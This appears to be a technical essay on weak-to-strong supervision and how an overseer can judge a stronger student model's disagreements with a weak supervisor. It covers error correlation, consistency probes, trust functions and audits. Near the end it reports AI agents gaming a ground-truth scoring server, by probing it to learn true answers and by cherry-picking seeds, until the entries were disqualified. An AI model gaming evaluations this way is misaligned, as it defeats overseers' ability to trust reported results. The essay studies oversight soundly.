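A student can be perfectly calibrated on held-out weak labels whether its disagreements with the supervisor are corrections or new errors. Suppose the supervisor's hard label matches the student's preferred answer on 800 of 1,000 questions, and the student cannot predict the exceptions. With enough training, the student's confidence in each preferred answer will be 0.8, which matches the rate of agreement. If the supervisor is right except for random errors on a fifth of the questions, the student's preferred answers are all right and its 200 disagreements are all corrections. If a systematic error makes the supervisor wrong on four-fifths of the questions, the student's preferred answers are all wrong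 and its 200 disagreements are all new errors.

The auxiliary confidence loss also changes what the student's confidence means. With a threshold of 0.5 and α = 0.75, the training target for a student that answers "yes" is 0.75 + 0.25u, where u is the weak label. If the supervisor answers "no", u is below 0.5, so the target lies between 0.75 and 0.875 whether or not "yes" is correct. Among these disagreements, the target is highest where the supervisor was least sure, so the student's confidence may partly reflect the supervisor's doubts.

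Real students stop well short of these targets, and knowledge from pretraining probably still affects their confidence, but an overseer would need true answers to measure this effect.

### Agreement between training runs

Two networks that are each wrong on 30% of examples could disagree on 0% to 60% of them. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that such networks often disagree on close to 30%. They trained pairs of image classifiers with the same design but different starting weights, a different order of training examples, or different training examples. The figures below are averages for networks trained on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories.

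| Difference between the two networks | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of examples | 33.5% | 30.2% |
| Training examples | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Training examples and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |

Measuring disagreement requires no true answers for the test images, so this looks like a way to estimate accuracy without them. Jiang and colleagues proved that the equality follows from calibration. Imagine many training runs, and take all the yes/no questions to which a share r of the runs answer "yes". Two random runs disagree on such a question with probability

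r(1 − r) + (1 − r)r = 2r(1 − r)

Suppose the runs are calibrated as a group, so that "yes" is the correct answer to a share r of these questions. A run is wrong with probability 1 − r when the correct answer is "yes" and with probability r when it is "no", so its error rate is 2r(1 − r), the same as the disagreement rate. With r = 0.8, both rates are 32%. If "yes" were correct for only half of these questions, the runs would still disagree 32% of the time, but their error rate would be 50%.

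Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the method is circular. In the theorem, the disagreement rate is the error rate that the group of runs predicts for itself, and checking that prediction requires true answers. They also found that calibration gets worse where the runs disagree more, which is where an overseer most needs it. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that checking calibration would defeat the purpose, but they think it can be assumed on data like the training data. On unfamiliar data, the disagreement rate matched the true error rate in some of their tests but not in others, for example when networks trained on photographs classified sketches.

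Those experiments used true answers as training labels. But the proof works for any labels, so for students trained on weak labels, it applies most naturally to the error measured against those weak labels. The earlier example of 1,000 questions, on which 80% of the weak labels match the student's preferred answer, illustrates this if 80% of training runs also give that answer.

| | Supervisor slips at random | Supervisor has a bad habit |
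|---|---|---|
| Two runs disagree | 32% | 32% |
| A run contradicts the weak label | 32% | 32% |
| A run is wrong | 20% | 80% |

Disagreement between runs correctly estimates how often a student contradicts its supervisor, but an overseer can count those contradictions directly. Disagreement between runs does not show whether the true error rate is 20% or 80%.

Students finetuned only briefly may not match their supervisor's labels closely. If the supervisor's random errors average out, separate finetuning runs will all agree on the right answer. But they will also agree if they have all learned the same systematic error, so agreement alone doesn't show that an answer is right.

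Repeating the training can still identify disagreements that arise by chance. If only 5 of 10 runs contradict the supervisor on a question, the result depends heavily on random details of training, and there is little reason to think the student knows something the supervisor doesn't. If all 10 do, the cause is something the runs have in common, which could be knowledge from pretraining or a popular misconception.

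### Accuracy from three raters

Raters who learned separately can reveal more. In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method for estimating the error rates of several raters from their answers alone. A simplified version shows how this is possible. Suppose the questions have two possible answers, equally common, and each rater is equally accurate on both kinds. Suppose also that the raters' errors are independent, so that one rater's mistake on a question makes the others no more likely to get it wrong. Two raters with accuracies p₁ and p₂ agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

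A = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives

2A − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

The quantity 2p − 1 is a rater's edge over guessing, which is 0 for a rater at chance and 1 for a perfect one. Each pair's agreement reveals the product of two edges, and three raters form three pairs:

| Pair | Agreement A | Product of edges, 2A − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Raters 1 and 2 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Raters 1 and 3 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
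| Raters 2 and 3 | 0.62 | 0.24 |

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the last gives the square of rater 1's edge, 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so the edge is 0.8. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives edges of 0.6 for rater 2 and 0.4 for rater 3. The accuracies are therefore 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7.

Edges of −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4, which correspond to accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, would produce the same agreement rates, so the method also assumes that the raters are mostly better than chance. Dawid and Skene's full version allows a rater to have different error rates for different answers. It estimates the answers from the ratings, then the raters' error rates from those answers, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

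If the assumptions hold, the method solves the overseer's problem. Suppose rater 1 is the student and rater 3 the supervisor. The student is right and the supervisor wrong on 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of questions, and the reverse happens on 0.1 × 0.7 = 7%. The student is therefore right in a fraction q = 27/34, or about 0.79, of their disagreements. Rater 2's answers also help judge individual disagreements. The student has a 94% chance of being right if rater 2 agrees with it, and a 49% chance if rater 2 agrees with the supervisor.

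Two raters are not enough because their agreement rate gives only one equation for two unknown accuracies. If a student and a supervisor agree on 66% of questions, the student may be 90% accurate and the supervisor 70%, or the other way round, or both may be about 78% accurate. More questions would only make the 66% estimate more precise.

Adding a third rater does not solve the problem if the student learned from the supervisor's labels, because copied errors make their errors dependent. Return to the supervisor with 70% accuracy whose student disagrees with it on 20% of questions, with a q of 0.75 and an accuracy of 80%. Add a third model that is also 80% accurate and makes independent errors. The three-rater method gives these estimates:

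| | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 70% | 82% |
| Student | 80% | 97% |
| Third model | 80% | 69% |

The copied errors raise the agreement between student and supervisor, and the method treats that agreement as evidence that both are accurate. The independent model agrees with them less often, so it appears the least accurate of the three. The estimates also imply that q is 0.90, when it is really 0.75.

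With four raters, there are six pairwise agreement rates and only four unknown accuracies, so dependence between the raters' errors can make the equations inconsistent. But if all four raters are equally accurate and every pair shares the same number of errors beyond what independence would predict, the equations still fit perfectly and every accuracy estimate is too high.

### How far models share their errors

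Using raters from different developers avoids errors copied directly from the supervisor, but the raters may still make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. For 349 models on another set of questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed.

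Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 130 models using their own similarity measure, which corrects for accuracy. They compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and the more capable models still made more similar errors. Question difficulty explained little of this. The assumption that raters make independent errors is therefore likely to be worse for strong models, which an overseer would most want as raters.

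In the weak-to-strong experiments, the less similar the student initially was to its supervisor, the more it gained from training on the supervisor's labels (correlation −0.85). The correlation was −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between the two models. An overseer without true answers could not calculate this similarity score, because it has to be corrected for accuracy.

A third model can also judge which of two conflicting answers is right. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. Even after correcting for accuracy, all nine gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own. For example, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against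 41%).

Kim and colleagues tested a simpler judge, which marks an answer correct if it matches the judge's own. This judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts the errors they share with it, and underrates more accurate models, because it rejects their right answers wherever it is wrong. So a judge weaker than the student will tend to mistake the student's corrections for new errors.

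A majority vote among models does not help much. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the true answer. The models' majority vote was 72.0% accurate and the best single model was 71.8% accurate, whereas a simulation in which the models' errors were independent predicted about 94% for the vote. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items, and on 29 of those they were all wrong.

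Kohli converts this overlap into an effective number of independent votes. If φ is the average correlation between two models' errors and k is the number of models, then

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

A panel of k = 9 models with an average correlation of φ = 0.391 is equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Smarter ways of combining the votes, including Dawid and Skene's method, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters, even with access to the correct answers.

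People disagreed on many of Kohli's items, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But when the models chose the better of two responses, the panel was still worth only about two votes.

### Consistency under rewording and negation

A student that answers "yes" to both a statement and its negation must be wrong about one of them, so this error can be detected without knowing the true answer. Consistent answers are much weaker evidence that the student is right, because it could be wrong about both.

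Suppose the supervisor answers "yes" to both "this contract is valid" and "this contract is not valid", while the student answers "yes" to one and "no" to the other. The supervisor is right exactly once. The student is either right both times or wrong both times, so its consistency doesn't show whether its one disagreement with the supervisor is a correction or a new error. Consistency across paraphrases has the same weakness, as the student that confused validity with truth showed.

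*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) is more optimistic. It introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS). For each question, a probe assigns one probability, a, to a text that ends in "yes" and another, b, to the same text ending in "no". It is trained to minimize

[a − (1 − b)]² + min(a, b)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from making the first zero by always outputting 0.5. The idea is that truth has this kind of consistency, and few other features inside a language model are likely to have it.

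*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that for any yes/no property of a question, there is a probe that tracks that property and has zero CCS loss. For example, a probe has zero loss if it outputs a = 1 and b = 0 for questions with more than ten words, and the reverse for all others. The theorem shows only that such probes exist. Which one training finds depends on which feature is most prominent in the activations.

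"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" showed that unsupervised methods can find the wrong feature. The prompts asked the language model Chinchilla whether film reviews were positive or negative, and each ended with the word "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) and two other unsupervised methods dropped to 50% accuracy on the reviews, and many of the CCS probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

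In a more realistic test, the prompts included an opinion, also assigned at random, from a character called Alice, and the methods recovered her opinion instead of the review's. In another test, Alice deliberately misclassified companies because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes matched her answers on companies while doing well on other topics, though the other two methods mostly classified the companies correctly.

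A weak supervisor could have the same effect as Alice. A student trained to predict the supervisor's labels may learn a feature for what the supervisor would answer, and that feature satisfies the CCS loss as well as the truth does. The consistency test cannot distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator, because the simulator's answers can be just as consistent.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt the reply that only a few features inside a model behave like truth, so people could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people can help a model predict internet text, and each set of beliefs can be consistent. They expected later methods that add consistency conditions to have the same problem.

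The strongest evidence on the other side is Wen and colleagues' success with ICM, which suggests that the concept people want is often the most prominent one. But their poem test showed that it is not always.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* does not claim that coherence can replace labels altogether, and describes the whole training process as semi-supervised.

Canavan and colleagues tried to make unsupervised methods less easily distracted by combining several predictors. This helped with some distracting features but did not fully solve the problem. They warn that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, where there are no true answers to check against. The 2023 objection therefore still holds. Searching for consistency can find the truth when truth is the most prominent consistent feature, but an overseer cannot tell from the consistency itself whether it is.

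### What unlimited unlabeled data leaves open

Li and Cai worked out what an overseer would still be missing after trying to make up for these weaknesses with more questions, supervisors and trained students. They studied numerical answers and squared error, with a student whose answers depend linearly on its training labels.

In their main example, three independent coin flips, u, z and v, describe each question, and each is either +1 or −1. The student can use u and z but not v. Two different truths then fit everything an overseer could observe:

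| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's label | 2u + z + v | 2u + z + v |
| Student's answer | 2u + z | 2u + z |
| True answer | u/2 + v | −u/2 − v |
| Supervisor's squared error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student's squared error | 4.25 | 8.25 |

The misfit between student and supervisor is 1 in both worlds. Training the student on the supervisor's labels increases the error by 1 in the first world and reduces it by 3 in the second. Any procedure that decides without true answers whether the student improves on the labels will be wrong at least half the time in one of the worlds.

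Only one number is missing. If the student is the closest fit to the labels within its class, as in the misfit theorem, then

gain = misfit − 2 × average of (true answer × leftover)

Here the leftover, the part of the label that the student did not reproduce, is v. The average is 1 in the first world and −1 in the second, so the gain is 1 − 2 = −1 in the first and 1 + 2 = 3 in the second. If the student's class contains the truth, the average is zero and the gain equals the misfit.

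With several supervisors, the overseer must also decide how much weight to give each one's labels. Li and Cai add a second supervisor whose labels are −2u + z − v. The best weights are 5/8 for the first supervisor and 3/8 for the second in one world, and the reverse in the other. Equal weights give a squared error 0.25 higher than the best weights in either world, and no method without true answers can guarantee a smaller average excess in both. An overseer who knew that the student's class contains the truth could tell whether the student improves, but might still not know the best weights.

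Disagreements between supervisors don't help with an error they all share, because it cancels out when their answers are compared.

Assumptions about the supervisors can partly make up for the missing true answers. One approach assumes that each supervisor's label is a multiple of the truth plus noise, and that this noise is unrelated to what the student learns from the other supervisors. With at least three supervisors, the unlabeled answers then determine everything needed to choose the weights except for one common scale factor. They do not show whether the student improves on the labels. Ordinary independence between the supervisors does not guarantee the noise condition, and an overseer cannot check it without true answers.

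A small number of true answers can show whether the student improves. In the two-world example, one exact answer is enough, because its product with v is always positive in the first world and negative in the second. In general, the number needed grows with the noise in the answers and with the inverse square of the gain or loss, so detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many answers.

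In simulations, Li and Cai made between 2 and 256 such decisions at once and aimed to get all of them right 90% of the time. When all the decisions depended on the same missing number, this took about 100 answers, however many decisions there were. When each decision depended on a different missing number, it took 175 to 749 answers.

If all answers lie between −1 and 1, choosing weights for m supervisors using n true answers gives an average extra squared error of at most (m − 1)/n. This limit depends on the number of supervisors but not on the size of the student. With five supervisors and 400 true answers, it is 0.01.

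These results come from theory and synthetic data, and the linear student is much simpler than a finetuned language model. They also concern average error, so they would not show whether the student is right on a particular question. Even for averages, a random sample can miss rare cases. If the supervisors share a large error on one question in 1,000, a random sample of 500 true answers has about a 61% chance of including none of those questions.

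## Using a few trusted answers

An overseer with some true answers can check whether a student is usually right when it contradicts its supervisor, instead of having to assume it. In Li and Cai's simulations, about 100 to 750 true answers were enough to decide whether students improved on average. The simplest way to use these answers is to audit a random sample of the disagreements.

### Auditing disagreements

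The overseer picks 100 questions at random from those on which student and supervisor differ, and sends them to a judge who is reliable but too expensive to use on everything. For code, this might be an engineer who spends a day testing each program. If the student is right in 65 of the 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval for q, the share of all disagreements that are corrections, runs from about 55% to 74%. The whole interval is above one half, so on a two-answer task the student is very probably more accurate than the supervisor. If they disagree on 20% of questions (D = 0.2), the gain in accuracy, D(2q − 1), is between about 2 and 9 percentage points.

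Sampling only the disagreements saves work, because 100 questions drawn from the whole set would include only about 20 disagreements. But the judge never sees a question on which the two models agree, so the audit cannot reveal copied errors. The audit estimates how much more accurate the student is than the supervisor, but both could still be wrong most of the time.

A larger sample narrows the interval. If the student is right in 650 of 1,000 cases, q is between about 62% and 68%, but each unchecked disagreement still has only about a 65% chance of being a correction.

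Splitting the sample can help with this. Suppose the overseer had drawn 50 disagreements on which the student was very confident and 50 on which it was less so:

| Student's confidence | Student right | 95% interval for q |
|---|---|---|
| High | 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% |
| Low | 20 of 50 | 28% to 54% |

The total is still 65 of 100, but the overseer now has good reason to keep the student's confident answers and little reason to keep the others. The overseer doesn't have to assume the student's confidence is calibrated here, because the judge has measured how often the student is right when it confidently disagrees.

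Topics can serve as groups too. If the groups differ in size, the overall estimate has to weight each one by its share of the disagreements. With 80% of disagreements in the high-confidence group, q would be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80.

If an overseer splits the trusted answers into too many groups, the student will do well in some of them by luck. With 100 answers divided evenly among 20 topics and a true q of 65% in every topic, the student will get five out of five in about two topics. It would be a mistake to pick out those topics afterwards as the ones where the student deserves trust.

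### When the judge makes the same mistakes

An audit measures how often the judge sides with the student. If the judge wrongly rejects a share b of the student's corrections and wrongly accepts a share c of its new errors, the result will on average be

measured q = q(1 − b) + (1 − q)c

| True q | Judge's mistakes | Measured q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | Makes the supervisor's mistake on 40% of corrections | 0.48 |
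| 0.40 | Makes the student's mistake on half of new errors | 0.70 |
| 0.80 | Wrong at random in 10% of cases | 0.74 |

The overseer would throw away a good student's corrections in the first row and keep a bad student's errors in the second. A larger sample makes both results worse because it narrows the interval around the wrong number. The random mistakes in the third row are less harmful because an overseer who knows their rate can correct for them: (0.74 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.80.

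A senior doctor who learned the same medical myth as the junior doctors is a poor judge of their disagreements with a student, however carefully the senior doctor reads each case. The patient's later test results would better show who was right. The judge needs a different source of evidence as well as more time.

### Critiques and debate

An AI model could also help a less expert judge by pointing out flaws in an answer, or two models could debate, one arguing for the student's answer and the other for the supervisor's. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) state their finding in the title of their paper, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. If this holds generally, experiments that use a small model in place of a human judge will underestimate how much debate can help people.

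In one such experiment, Wen and colleagues trained the strong student to write critiques that would help the weak supervisor judge chat responses. This was one of four earlier methods they tuned before turning to Claude agents, and none of the four recovered more than 23% of the gap. The supervisor had only half a billion parameters, so a person might have made better use of the critiques.

Help from an AI model can also influence judges without making them more accurate. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) describes reviewers who checked AI-generated video adverts for errors. A majority of reviewers marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes when they could see AI checkers' findings, while reviewers marked it wrong in 26% on average when the findings were hidden. These measures are not quite comparable, but the difference is large. The checkers may have found real faults that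 tired reviewers missed, or their findings may have led reviewers to see faults that weren't there. Still, reviewers rejected 153 of the 187 problems that the pronunciation checker flagged.

*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a very small test in which four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The paper raises the possibility that the critique anchored their ratings. If so, four judges who read the same critique may provide little more evidence than one. An overseer could ask each judge for a verdict before and after showing the critique, then use trusted answers to check whether the changes made the verdicts more accurate.

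### Learning which weak labels to trust

An audit uses each true answer once. *Trust Functions* uses true answers from one dataset to judge weak labels on another. Its method works like this:

1. The supervisor answers questions that have known answers.
2. A small neural network receives the supervisor's internal activations at the last token of each answer and learns to predict whether the answer is right. This network is the trust function.
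3. The supervisor answers new questions, and the trust function scores each answer from 0 to 1.
4. The student trains only on the answers with the highest scores.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure the trust function by AUC and purity. AUC is the chance that the function scores a random correct label above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Purity is the share of selected labels that are correct. They measure the student by "recovery", its gain from training on weak labels as a share of its gain from training on the same number of true answers. The table shows the results for Qwen3 models.

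| Domain | AUC | Purity | Recovery, unfiltered | Recovery, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 0.92 | 98% | 71–87% | 93–104% |
| Mathematics | 0.83 | 69% | 73–84% | 91–93% |
| Chess | 0.91 | 95% | 71–96% | 98–110% |

Recovery measures gains from the untrained student's accuracy, whereas PGR measures them from the supervisor's. On world knowledge, for example, the open model OLMo2-13B scored 73.8% before training and its supervisor only 43.1%, so its PGR would have been 81% even without training. Unfiltered weak labels raised its accuracy to 74.7%, filtered ones to 80.9% and true answers to 81.2%. Recovery therefore shows the benefit of filtering much more clearly here.

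In one mathematics test, training on a smaller model's labels helped only when they were filtered. Llama 3.1 8B solved 45.8% of problems before training, 43.0% after training on the unfiltered labels and 51.1% after training on the filtered ones. It solved 51.7% after training on true answers.

The world knowledge results may be too favorable. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained the trust function on MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions, and then used it to score labels on five other datasets. With the Qwen supervisor, its AUC was above 0.99 on three of them (the two parts of ARC, and OpenBookQA), but 0.85 on SciQ and 0.76 on SocialIQA. The training set commonly distributed with MMLU includes questions from other datasets, among them ARC and OpenBookQA. The researchers report taking about 100,000 examples from MMLU, which is the size of that set. If they used it, the trust function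 was probably trained on many of the questions on which it did well.

On SciQ and SocialIQA, students trained on filtered labels were still about 1.3 points more accurate on average than those trained on unfiltered labels. But they were only about 0.2 points more accurate than students trained on labels chosen by a simpler rule, the supervisor's confidence after seeing five solved examples. The chess results do not have this problem, because the trust function learned from separate puzzles.

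### Limits of trust functions

The trust function needs labeled questions in the same format as the new ones. It had an average AUC of 0.92 on the five multiple-choice datasets when trained on MMLU, but an AUC of 0.556, barely better than guessing, when trained on chess puzzles. Uzunoğlu and colleagues conclude that the signal depends partly on the task format. An overseer who has correct answers only for short factual questions could not expect a trust function trained on them to work on long computer programs.

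It also needs more than a few true answers to work well. In chess, it reached an AUC of 0.76 with 100 labeled puzzles, 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 50,000.

Someone then has to decide how many labels to keep. In the world knowledge experiments, Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept as many labels as there were correct weak labels, up to 2,000. They did not use the true answers to choose which labels to keep, but a real overseer could not have counted the correct ones.

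They also tested a more realistic procedure on chess. They used 3,000 puzzles with known answers to find the lowest trust score above which no more than 10% of labels should be wrong. On other puzzles, this threshold kept 16% of the labels, and fewer than 10% of those were wrong. But the researchers had compared 3,000 possible thresholds, which weakens the statistical guarantee. About 470 of the 3,000 puzzles scored above the chosen threshold, and a sample of that size requires a safety margin of about 5 percentage points for chance. Correcting for the number of thresholds compared raises the margin to about 10 points, which would use up the whole error allowance even if every selected label were right. The researchers acknowledge that no threshold passed the corrected test.

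A bigger problem is that trust functions use the supervisor's activations, which human supervisors don't provide. A similar function might be trained on the question, the answer and the person's record on earlier questions, but these experiments don't show how well that would work.

### A chain with filtered labels

Filtering also improved the chess chain of Qwen3 models. The final 14-billion-parameter student solved 48.2% of puzzles, compared with 44.1% when it learned directly from the smallest model's filtered labels and 40.0% with the same number of true answers. Each new supervisor needed its own trust function, so the chain used true answers at every step.

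Weak labels could beat the answer key partly because the trust function selected easier puzzles. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues picked labels at random from puzzles of the same difficulty, the two smaller students did better than with ordinary weak-label training, but the two larger ones did slightly worse.

The trust function selected some of the supervisor's moves that the dataset marked as wrong, but a chess engine often rated these moves above the listed solutions. Replacing them with the listed solutions changed fewer than 5% of the labels and slightly lowered accuracy at every student size. In an audit, a judge could likewise mark a student's good move as an error if the answer key lists only one solution.

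### What a distrusted label shows about the student

On a yes/no question, a low trust score for the supervisor's answer supports a student that disagrees. If there is a 90% chance that the supervisor's "yes" is wrong, there is the same chance that the student's "no" is right. An overseer could therefore use trust scores to judge individual disagreements, which an audit cannot do, as long as the scores are accurate on disagreements in particular.

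With more possible answers, this no longer works. Suppose the supervisor chooses A on a four-choice question, the student chooses B, and there is a 90% chance that A is wrong. The right answer could still be C or D. If the student is only guessing among the other three, B has a 30% chance of being right. In chess there may be dozens of legal moves, so showing that the supervisor's move is bad is very weak evidence that the student's is good.

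The trust function only removes labels, so it does not have to determine whether the student or the supervisor is right. The student trains on the questions whose labels are kept and answers the others from what it knows. Using the student's own answers as labels requires predicting when the student is right.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* uses a classifier to predict whether the student will answer a question correctly. To train it, the researchers tested the student on questions from ARC, a set of science questions, and recorded which ones it got right. On a new question, the student's answer replaces the weak label if the classifier gives that answer more than an 80% chance of being correct.

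This method beat the confidence loss in all six comparisons reported in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. On BoolQ with GPT-2 as supervisor, the selective method had a PGR of 15%, compared with −11% for the confidence loss. On CosmosQA with Qwen-1.8B as supervisor, it had a PGR of 45%, compared with 21%. But the selective method, unlike the confidence loss, had access to true answers from ARC.

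Another test suggests that part of the benefit came from those answers rather than from the choice of labels. The researchers trained the student to predict what it knew but still used the weak label on every question. With Qwen-1.8B as supervisor, this raised PGR on SciQ from 45% to 64%, compared with 71% for the full method. The choice of labels mattered more on CosmosQA, where the same training raised PGR from 21% to 30% and the full method raised it to 45%.

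The prediction did not work on every new task. The classifier trained on ARC had an AUC of 0.89 on SciQ and about 0.8 on BoolQ and CosmosQA, but 0.48 on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. That is slightly worse than guessing, even though the paper claims generalization to mathematics. Even when trained on GSM8K itself, the classifier had an AUC of only 0.69.

The 80% rule also doesn't account for the supervisor's reliability. If a student has an 85% chance of being right on a yes/no question and a supervisor with independent errors disagrees, the student's chance of being right falls to 71% when the supervisor is 70% accurate and to 39% when the supervisor is 90% accurate. In the second case, using the student's answer would probably be a mistake.

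### Losing the hard questions

Strict filtering makes labels more accurate but leaves mostly easy questions. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had the supervisor solve each mathematics problem ten times and kept the problem if one answer came up often enough. Stricter thresholds gave more accurate labels, but past a certain point the student got worse.

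At the strictest threshold, average difficulty fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and the share of counting and probability problems fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. A strong student is most likely to outperform its supervisor on the excluded problems, so training on the rest gives it little practice where its own ability matters most.

This may also explain a weak result for trust functions. On chess, 93% of the filtered labels were right, but the larger OLMo students trained on them solved only about 41% of puzzles, compared with more than 52% after training on true answers. If the selected puzzles were mostly easy, accurate labels would not have been enough to close the gap.

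To recover the hard problems, Shi and colleagues trained the student on the filtered set and had it solve the discarded problems ten times each. They added its consistent answers to the training set, then trained a fresh copy of the strong model on the expanded set. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Student and test | All weak labels | Filtered | With the student's labels added |
|---|---|---|---|
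| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | 75.2 | 80.3 | 81.5 |
| Llama 3 70B, MATH | 27.2 | 34.4 | 35.2 |
| DeepSeek 67B, GSM8K | 62.4 | 71.1 | 72.9 |
| DeepSeek 67B, MATH | 16.8 | 21.2 | 21.8 |

Filtering gave most of the improvement. The additional gains on MATH amount to only three or four of the 500 test problems, so they could easily be due to chance, but accuracy rose in all four rows. Adding all of the student's answers, including the inconsistent ones, did not help and usually lowered accuracy. If the student is consistently wrong, this method would train it on its own mistakes.

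The filter uses no true answers, but Shi and colleagues used them to choose its threshold. For DeepSeek on MATH, accuracy after filtering was 21.2% when at least 30% of the supervisor's answers had to match, and 17.6% when at least half did. An overseer without true answers would not have known which threshold produced the better student. Shi and colleagues say the best threshold varies significantly between tasks, and they leave choosing it automatically to future work.

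### Choosing a method by its score

The Anthropic experiment shows how much true answers can contribute in this way, even if no student trains on them. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel and shared their findings on a forum. They had weak labels but no true ones. To test a method, an agent sent the student's predictions to a server, which compared them with ground truth and returned the PGR. The agents could do this any number of times.

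The agents took five days and about $18,000 to raise the best PGR on chat preferences from 0.23 to 0.97. Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93, but not the one that reached 0.97. The method names below are simplified.

| Method | PGR | What happens to a disputed weak label |
|---|---|---|
| Truth probe and search | 0.93 | Training mostly ignores it |
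| Estimated labels | 0.78 | A weighted judgment replaces it and may reverse it |
| Selection by similarity | 0.75 | Training drops it if it fits poorly with the student's representations |
| Confident labels first | 0.68 | Training keeps it but may use it later |
| Learnability | 0.62 | A prediction from the strong model replaces it |

Most of these methods let the student overrule its supervisor. The first runs contrast-consistent search (CCS) on the student's activations and gives little weight to labels that conflict with the result. After briefly training the student on weak labels, it adjusts the student to be confident and to prefer the same response regardless of order. This second stage uses no labels, so it doesn't train the student to agree with the supervisor.

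The second method estimates the true label from both models. Suppose the student gives response A an 80% chance of being better, but the supervisor prefers B. If the method estimates that the supervisor picks B 40% of the time when A is better and 70% of the time when B is better, the chance that A is better is

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.70

The training label then favors A. The method has to estimate the 40% and 70% without true answers, so it could be wrong about how much to trust each model.

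The third method keeps labels that are predictable from the student's representations and that similar examples share. This removes random mistakes, but it could keep the supervisor's systematic mistakes, which are also predictable and shared by similar examples. It could also drop labels that are unusual but correct.

Each method rests on assumptions like these, and the agents did not have to know in advance which ones were true. They could try a method, see its PGR and keep it if the score was high. The true answers never served as training labels, but they determined which methods the agents kept. Using the ground-truth score to decide when to stop training has the same effect on a smaller scale.

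Some agents got more from the server than they should have. An agent could work out the true answer to a question by changing its prediction for that question and seeing whether the PGR rose or fell, and agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about. Others tried many random seeds, kept the best-scoring model and used it to train the next one. On mathematics, an agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and ignored the supervisor altogether. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified entries like these.

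Choosing the best of many methods can also mislead, even when it is done honestly. Suppose an overseer tests 20 methods on separate samples of 100 disagreements, and every method produces students that are right exactly half the time. The chance that at least one student will be right in 60 or more cases is about 44%. A score of 60 would be just enough to put a 95% interval above one half for a method chosen in advance, but it is close to what the best of 20 would score by luck.

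The agents' best method also worked on tasks that they had not used to develop it, so its success was not just luck. Its PGR was 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in code, about double the human baseline for code. The second-best method reached 0.75 in mathematics but made results worse in code. Wen and colleagues explain that this method relied heavily on the student's untrained predictions, which were much less accurate for code.

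The lack of a significant gain on Claude Sonnet 4 has a similar explanation. Anthropic's announcement says the researchers tried the agents' most effective method, but the technical post identifies the method they tried as the estimated-labels method, which had scored 0.78. The untrained model's preferences between responses were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they did not elicit those preferences well, because they asked the model only for an immediate choice between A and B.

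Later results on transfer were more encouraging. In a study of ten alignment failures, such as deception, Anthropic found that the agents' best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents again needed benchmarks to score their methods.

No server could return a PGR for questions that people cannot answer. An overseer would have to choose a method using questions with known answers and hope that it works on the harder ones, where the student's abilities and the supervisor's mistakes may differ. If a judge can answer even a few of the harder questions, it would be better to save those answers for a final audit than to use them to choose the method.
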